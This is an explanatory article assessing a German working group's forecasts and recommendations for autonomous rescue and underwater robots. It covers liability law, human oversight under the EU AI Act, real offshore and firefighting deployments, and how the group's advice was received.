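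In the group's rescue scenario, if a defective robot drops a casualty, that person can claim compensation from the manufacturer under the directive. In the underwater scenario, if a robot rams a wind turbine, the wind-farm company cannot claim under the directive, which protects only natural persons and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The company has to rely on its contracts, its insurance and ordinary fault-based law. In space, the Liability Convention of 1972 makes the launching state liable for damage on the ground regardless of fault, but for damage in orbit only where there was fault.

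If a fire service misuses a robot that has no defect, the victim generally has to prove fault. In Germany the claim normally goes against the public body rather than the individual firefighter. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year.

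The EU's AI Act comes closest to the white paper's idea of a person in charge. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them, and can stay alert to the danger of relying on them too much. Oversight has to suit the risk, the degree of autonomy and the context, which could allow a seabed robot to work without a live link. The Act also requires automatic logs. Its high-risk list includes triage systems for emergency patients, so a robot that ranks casualties would probably count as high-risk, while one that inspects turbines may well not.

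These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain other EU safety laws cover, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay also affects liability, because under the new product rules courts presume a defect if a product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question. Until the AI Act's duties apply, victims cannot use a breach of them to trigger that presumption.

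A liability gap remains when a robot without a defect hurts someone and nobody was at fault, for instance because the robot made a reasonable choice in a bad situation. German law already makes keepers of cars and aircraft, including drones, liable without fault, but it has no such general rule for robots. Extending this keeper liability to robots would close the gap. Kirchner mentioned keeper liability in 2017 as one option under discussion, but the group's two papers don't take it up.

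### Does a lost robot belong to its finder?

The 2019 report makes one definite legal claim, that under current international maritime law unmanned systems in international waters belong to whoever finds them. It gives no source, and the claim is generally wrong. Under the International Convention on Salvage of 1989, someone who saves a vessel or other property from danger at sea earns a reward of no more than the value of what they saved, and the owner still owns it. A finder may be able to acquire property that its owner has given up, but the owner of a robot with a broken motor usually wants it back. A robot that is working normally is not in danger, so taking it aboard earns no reward.

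The claim does point to a practical risk, because a drifting robot looks abandoned and its owner may be far away. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel picked up a US Navy underwater glider in the South China Sea. China returned it five days later, after the United States protested. A private company would have less leverage, so it should at least fit its robots with a label and a locator beacon.

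The group's two technical safeguards against someone using a stolen robot, geofencing and enforced rules, both have practical drawbacks. Geofencing works only if the robot knows where it is, and satellite navigation fails under water. The Hightech-Forum also listed positioning in buildings and tunnels as a problem that needed long-term research. A robot that loses its position must either stop, possibly in the middle of a rescue, or carry on without the geofence. If the incident commander cannot override enforced rules, the human no longer has the final say, but a thief with the right password could also use any override. Requiring a second person to confirm an override would help but cause some delay.

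### Trust from operators and from the public

The group uses "trust" in two senses, and with operators it means reliance. Beyerer and colleagues write that people can turn their attention elsewhere only if they believe the robot can do its job. They also write that a human will always ensure that the process is reliable, so that trust can develop. These statements are in tension, because the operator may stop watching a process whose reliability depends on the operator watching it. Operators should rely on a robot as far as its record justifies, which requires knowing how often its confident judgments have proved right.

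For the public, trust means accepting learning systems. The 2019 report argues that only people who understand how these systems work, and what good they do, will support their development, so it recommends projects that inform the public. In a chapter of *Robots in Care and Everyday Life*, Engel (2023), Straube (the white paper's project leader) and five other colleagues argue instead that trust lets people manage without such understanding: a driver doesn't need to know how to build a car, but has to trust the engineers who built it.

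The book is based on a project in which Kirchner's institute took part. In 2019 the researchers surveyed a representative sample of 216 residents of the Bremen region. About three in four had a positive image of robots, according to the University of Bremen's *What Use Is the Best Robot If No One Wants It?*. Respondents ranked space and deep-sea research second and third among the areas where robots should have priority, and search and rescue also ranked high. Care was much less popular. Asked about a future in which people and robots share the care of patients, 37 percent found the use of care robots "not so good" and 23 percent "not good at all". With a sample of this size, chance could shift these figures by six or seven points either way, and a sample from one city region does not represent Germany as a whole.

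Engel concludes that people become warier the closer they come to robots. But respondents ranked rescue high even though rescue robots may have to touch injured people, so distance cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps people accept a robot more readily when the alternative is to send a firefighter into a collapsing building. Respondents also worried less about faulty technology than about whether it would respect ethical standards, especially in choosing job applicants. Explaining how a robot works will not settle that worry. Clear rules on who decides and who pays for harm might help more, and the 2019 report lists clarifying responsibility as one of its measures for building public trust.

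## Did the forecasts come true, and who took up the advice?

In its 2019 report, the Plattform Lernende Systeme working group described one mission under water and another at a burning chemical factory. It thought both would be feasible in about four to six years, between mid-2023 and mid-2025. It attached conditions, including public funding until the technology was ready for market, test sites in the open sea and independent certification. The group predicted that such missions would be feasible, not common, so the fair test is whether anyone has carried one out in earnest and how much the robots did alone.

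### Robots that live on the seabed

The group wrote that ships for trips to offshore wind farms cost six-figure sums a day and that divers there sometimes risk their lives. In the underwater scenario, the robot therefore stays at the wind farm, in a dock on the seabed where it charges its battery and receives its orders. It finds its way to a turbine by landmarks such as pipelines, inspects the foundation and updates its map. It makes repairs itself or leaves them to specialised robots. If its drive fails, two other robots carry it back to the dock. Between missions it learns from the data it has collected.

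Oil and gas companies have come closest to this. At the Njord field in the Norwegian Sea, the Italian contractor Saipem runs an underwater drone called Hydrone-R for the energy company Equinor, which has extended the contract to the end of 2034. According to Saipem's figures in Petronotícias' *SAIPEM AMPLIA CONTRATO COM EQUINOR PARA SERVIÇOS SUBMARINOS AUTÔNOMOS ATÉ 2034* (2026), the drone has spent about 800 days on the seabed, including 240 without a break. Saipem's staff steered it on some tasks, and it did others fully autonomously. The 800 days include both, so they show the drone's endurance but don't measure its autonomy. A larger remotely operated vehicle supports it. Saipem also states in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Saipem* (2026) that its drones can stay down for twelve months, about one and a half times the longest run it reports from Njord.

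Saipem's FlatFish has gone further towards autonomy. *Surveys, Offshore Energy Inspections Leverage Autonomous Technology* (Laursen, 2026) reports that in acceptance tests with the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, it inspected structures and pipelines and measured wall thickness and corrosion protection in fully autonomous missions. Petrobras then approved the last phase of the project, which is meant to bring FlatFish into use in ultra-deep water. Kirchner's institute in Bremen had developed the original FlatFish with the Brazilian research centre SENAI CIMATEC in the mid-2010s, as a vehicle that would stay on the seabed, so the group knew first-hand what such a robot could do. Equinor and Saipem also began working together in 2019, the year of the report, so this part of the forecast was sound but not especially bold.

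Wind farms, where the group had set its scenario, are behind. In 2022 researchers spent four days inspecting the foundations of three turbines at Blyth in northern England with a remotely operated vehicle they had modified to work autonomously. *EDF, ORCA Hub in 'First' Autonomous ROV Wind Farm Foundation Inspection* (Marine Technology News, 2022) describes this as probably the first inspection of its kind. By September 2024 the company Beam had used an autonomous vehicle to inspect the steel foundations of the Seagreen wind farm off Scotland, according to *AI-Driven Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Makes Debut Offshore Scotland* (offshoreWIND.biz, 2024). Beam says its technology needs no human intervention and cuts inspection times by up to half. This was a real inspection within the forecast period, but the vehicle was not resident at the site. In July 2026 Norwegian researchers were still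 developing robots that stay on the seabed and monitor cables and pipelines, according to *Utvikler roboter som skal bo og jobbe under vann* (Tu.no, 2026).

Repair is further off than inspection. The British project UNITE was running trials in November 2024 to let underwater robots work autonomously in turbulent seas, according to the University of Oxford's *AI to enable autonomous underwater robots to maintain offshore wind farms* (2024). In an article of the same title in The Engineer, project manager David Morrison called the results promising, but he was describing robots keeping steady contact with a structure, which they must manage before they can clean or mend anything. Waves probably explain part of the delay at wind farms, because they stir up the shallow water where turbines stand, while deep oil fields are calm. *Offshore subsea IMR operations* (2026), a journal review of inspection,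 maintenance and repair, supports this ranking of oil ahead of wind. It gives pipelines and lattice foundations the highest current scores for automation and wind turbines and dams the lowest, although it expects wind to become the top priority.

The group also underestimated a simpler way to get people off ships. OceanAlpha, another company that Laursen covers, has built an uncrewed surface vessel that carries a remotely operated underwater vehicle to the site. Operators control both from land, so no crew goes to sea and no autonomous robot is needed. Haagensen (2026), an executive of the marine robotics company Ocean Infinity, writes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* that "Uncrewed doesn't mean unattended." The company's staff watch several vessels from a control centre and step in when necessary. Kirchner's 2020 idea of linking underwater robots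 to specialists at home came closer to this way of working.

### The fire at the chemical factory

The land scenario starts with an explosion. Several drones map the site without pilots and measure pollutants and air currents so the incident command can predict where the cloud will drift. Ground robots scout routes, keep up communications, monitor the physical condition of rescuers and casualties, and help with first aid or transport. People direct them by speech and gesture, and the robots also detect signals such as where someone is looking. Afterwards, mainly autonomous robots decontaminate soil and buildings, possibly for years. They use measurements of the remaining contamination to improve their method, while other robots clean, repair and reload them.

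The German Rescue Robotics Centre in Dortmund has taken research robots to real emergencies. After a fire in February 2021 at a Berlin factory hall that contained hazardous substances, its team flew drones around and through the damaged building. People piloted the drones indoors, and software combined the pictures into a 3D model. The firefighters could not get the information they needed from the model, so the researchers built a viewer that let them move from one 360-degree photograph to the next. The team also worked after the flood in Erftstadt in July 2021 and after a large residential fire in Essen in February 2022. These missions resemble the opening of the group's scenario, except that pilots did what the swarm was supposed to do.

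The main German project on decontamination is ROBDEKON, which the research ministry has funded since 2018 and Beyerer's Fraunhofer institute coordinates, with DFKI as a partner. Its converted excavators can remove a layer of soil autonomously on a test ground, and operators can take over from a control station. That is one step of the job under good conditions, far short of a fleet that works on a contaminated site for years and gets better at it. Real nuclear clean-up still depends heavily on remote control. In November 2024, the operator of the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan used a remotely controlled telescopic device to recover its first sample of melted fuel, which weighed less than a gram.

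In March 2025, towards the end of the forecast period, the renamed working group published the white paper *KI in der Robotik* ("AI in robotics"), which does not list Frank Kirchner among its 19 authors. In it, Beyerer and Elsa Kirchner note that money may be tighter in rescue and disaster relief than in industry, and they call for a public discussion of how to make rescue robots economically viable. Armin Wedler, who co-authored both this paper and the 2021 one, adds that forecasts of robots in all kinds of unstructured environments went unfulfilled for a long time, and that faster computers may now be changing this.

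The land forecast was therefore too optimistic, and economics may explain this as well as technology does. Suppose a resident robot works every week and saves a wind-farm or oil company 20 ship days a year at €100,000 each. The company saves €2 million a year. A city fire service may face a chemical explosion only once in a decade, so a robot built for that job mostly stands in a garage, and nobody learns to use it well. The 2019 report rated the two scenarios as equally close to being realised, although only the offshore one had a customer who would save money from the first day.

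### What became of the recommendations

The group had anticipated that finding customers would be a problem. Public bodies buy most civil protection equipment, and the group complained in its report that they often reject innovative solutions for the sake of supposed savings. More flexible procurement was one of the group's main requests to politicians.

| Advice of 2019 | Closest development | Did the group bring it about? |
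|---|---|---|
| Shared test sites, run by research institutes and open to companies and users | ROBDEKON and the Rescue Robotics Centre (2018); Robotics Institute Germany, a ministry-funded network of 14 universities and institutes that is to share equipment (2024) | Not the two centres, which came first; possibly the network in part |
| Common pools of data for training and testing | International collections of robot data, with German participation | Unlikely |
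| Prize challenges | Competitions by SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, including one for autonomous drone flight | Unlikely, as the cabinet decided to found the agency in 2018 |
| Common standards and independent certification | New ISO safety standards for industrial and service robots | Unlikely, as these are general standards |
| Flexible public procurement | A cabinet bill of August 2025 to speed up public purchasing | Unlikely, as it covers purchases of every kind |

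Ministry officials attended the group's meetings as guests and could have taken ideas from them without citing a report. But the ministry was already paying for ROBDEKON and the Dortmund centre, in which members of the group took part, so the ministry may equally have influenced the group, with the group recommending more of what its members were already doing.

The best evidence that the 2019 report did not have a large influence comes from the platform itself. Beyerer and Elsa Kirchner list the test sites and programmes that now exist but credit none of them to the report, though they had every reason to mention a success. In 2024 the economics ministry planned a multi-site test centre for AI-based robots, very close to what the group had asked for. The white paper attributes that plan to ideas from the Chancellor's council on the future (*Zukunftsrat*) and calls on the next government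 to take it up again.

The 2025 white paper also repeats several requests from 2019 almost unchanged. It calls for shared data, because a lack of recordings of robots at work holds back machine learning in robotics, and it advises researchers and companies to save whatever data they may legally keep. It also calls for certification. Official requirements are still lacking for robots that keep learning while in use, especially near people. The European Union supports test facilities for farming, health, cities and manufacturing, but none of these covers collapsed buildings or the deep sea.

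The group advised making prizes large enough for entrants to expect a gain on average. If ten equally good teams each spend €500,000, a single prize has to exceed €5 million, since each team has a one-in-ten chance of winning it. A smaller prize attracts mainly teams that have other funding or want publicity. SPRIND avoids this problem by paying selected teams while they work. This suits small firms better because they do not have to finance years of development for a one-in-ten chance of winning.

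### Reception

In 2019 the press mostly repeated the platform's press release. It spread the message that robots could protect rescue workers, but did not test the forecast or ask who would pay. The 2021 white paper has stayed in use longer, at least within the platform. Beyerer and Elsa Kirchner cite it for variable autonomy, for the competence analysis and for its account of a robot's working steps. Their bibliography omits the 2019 report. Four of the five people who wrote the 2021 paper also signed the newer one that cites it, so these citations show continuity but are weak evidence of its standing among other researchers.

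The spread of the term "variable autonomy" does not prove that researchers took it from the group, since roboticists at the University of Birmingham had already published experiments under that name in 2016. A claim of wider influence would need a report from a fire service that had tried the scheme, a critique from a lawyer or engineer with no stake in the platform, or a ministry paper that gave the group's advice as the reason for a decision. Press reports and the platform's own citations provide none of these.

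### From the disaster zone to the care home

Only two of the seven uses covered in the 2025 white paper, grasping objects on other planets and recovering objects from the sea, are in hostile environments. The others are wearable robots for rehabilitation, waste sorting, grinding and polishing in workshops, pruning fruit trees, and support for carers. Rescue is not included. Beyerer and Elsa Kirchner attribute the shift towards people to advances in machine learning, a shortage of skilled workers and falling prices. Start-ups now sell robots for under €5,000 that are comparable to an industrial robot that cost about €100,000 some ten years ago, but programming a robot costs many times more than the machine. A robot that learns from the people around it would save much of that expense. The group thus took up care, one of the less popular uses in the Bremen survey.

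Much of the old subject remains unfinished, particularly at sea. About 1.6 million tonnes of munitions from the world wars lie in German coastal waters. Some survey vehicles already search for them without an operator because communication under water is poor, but experts do most of the reading out and classifying of the data by hand. It is also unclear who would pay for the recovery.

In the updated version of variable autonomy, a robot's autonomy would still rise and fall during a mission, but it could also rise over the longer term as the robot learns from each intervention. A person first steers the robot or demonstrates the task. The robot then proposes actions and waits for approval, later acts while the person corrects it, and finally asks for help only when it is struggling or unsure. A hard new problem can return it to an earlier stage, and it still needs the competence analysis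 to recognize such a problem. Four years after the proposal, the authors call variable autonomy a vision and ask for more research on moving smoothly between its levels.

Learning from people is risky because people make mistakes and some may mean harm. In 2021 the advice was that a person should select the training data after a mission. The 2025 paper adds that the robot should recognise inconsistent or uncertain feedback, and that the robot's makers should decide who may teach it what. People should approve newly learned skills, and learning must not take the robot outside its core tasks.

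The group's position on safety has become clearer. It had already suggested in 2019 that software should enforce explicit rules. The new paper requires the part that enforces them to be independent of the AI. This part checks each action against the rules while the robot is running and either releases or blocks it. The weighted function of 2021 had no such veto. Mechanical limits add a second barrier. An exoskeleton's motor could in principle turn a shoulder through a full circle, so engineers fit a physical stop that keeps the joint from going too far, whatever the software has learned.

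Such a barrier works well for angles, speeds and forces, which engineers can specify in advance. It helps less when a confused patient refuses a drink that the robot has learned to offer. In a rescue the incident commander decides, but in a care home the patient also has a claim to decide. Beyerer and Elsa Kirchner recognise this and want experts and those affected, including people in care, to discuss how much freedom to decide the individual should keep.
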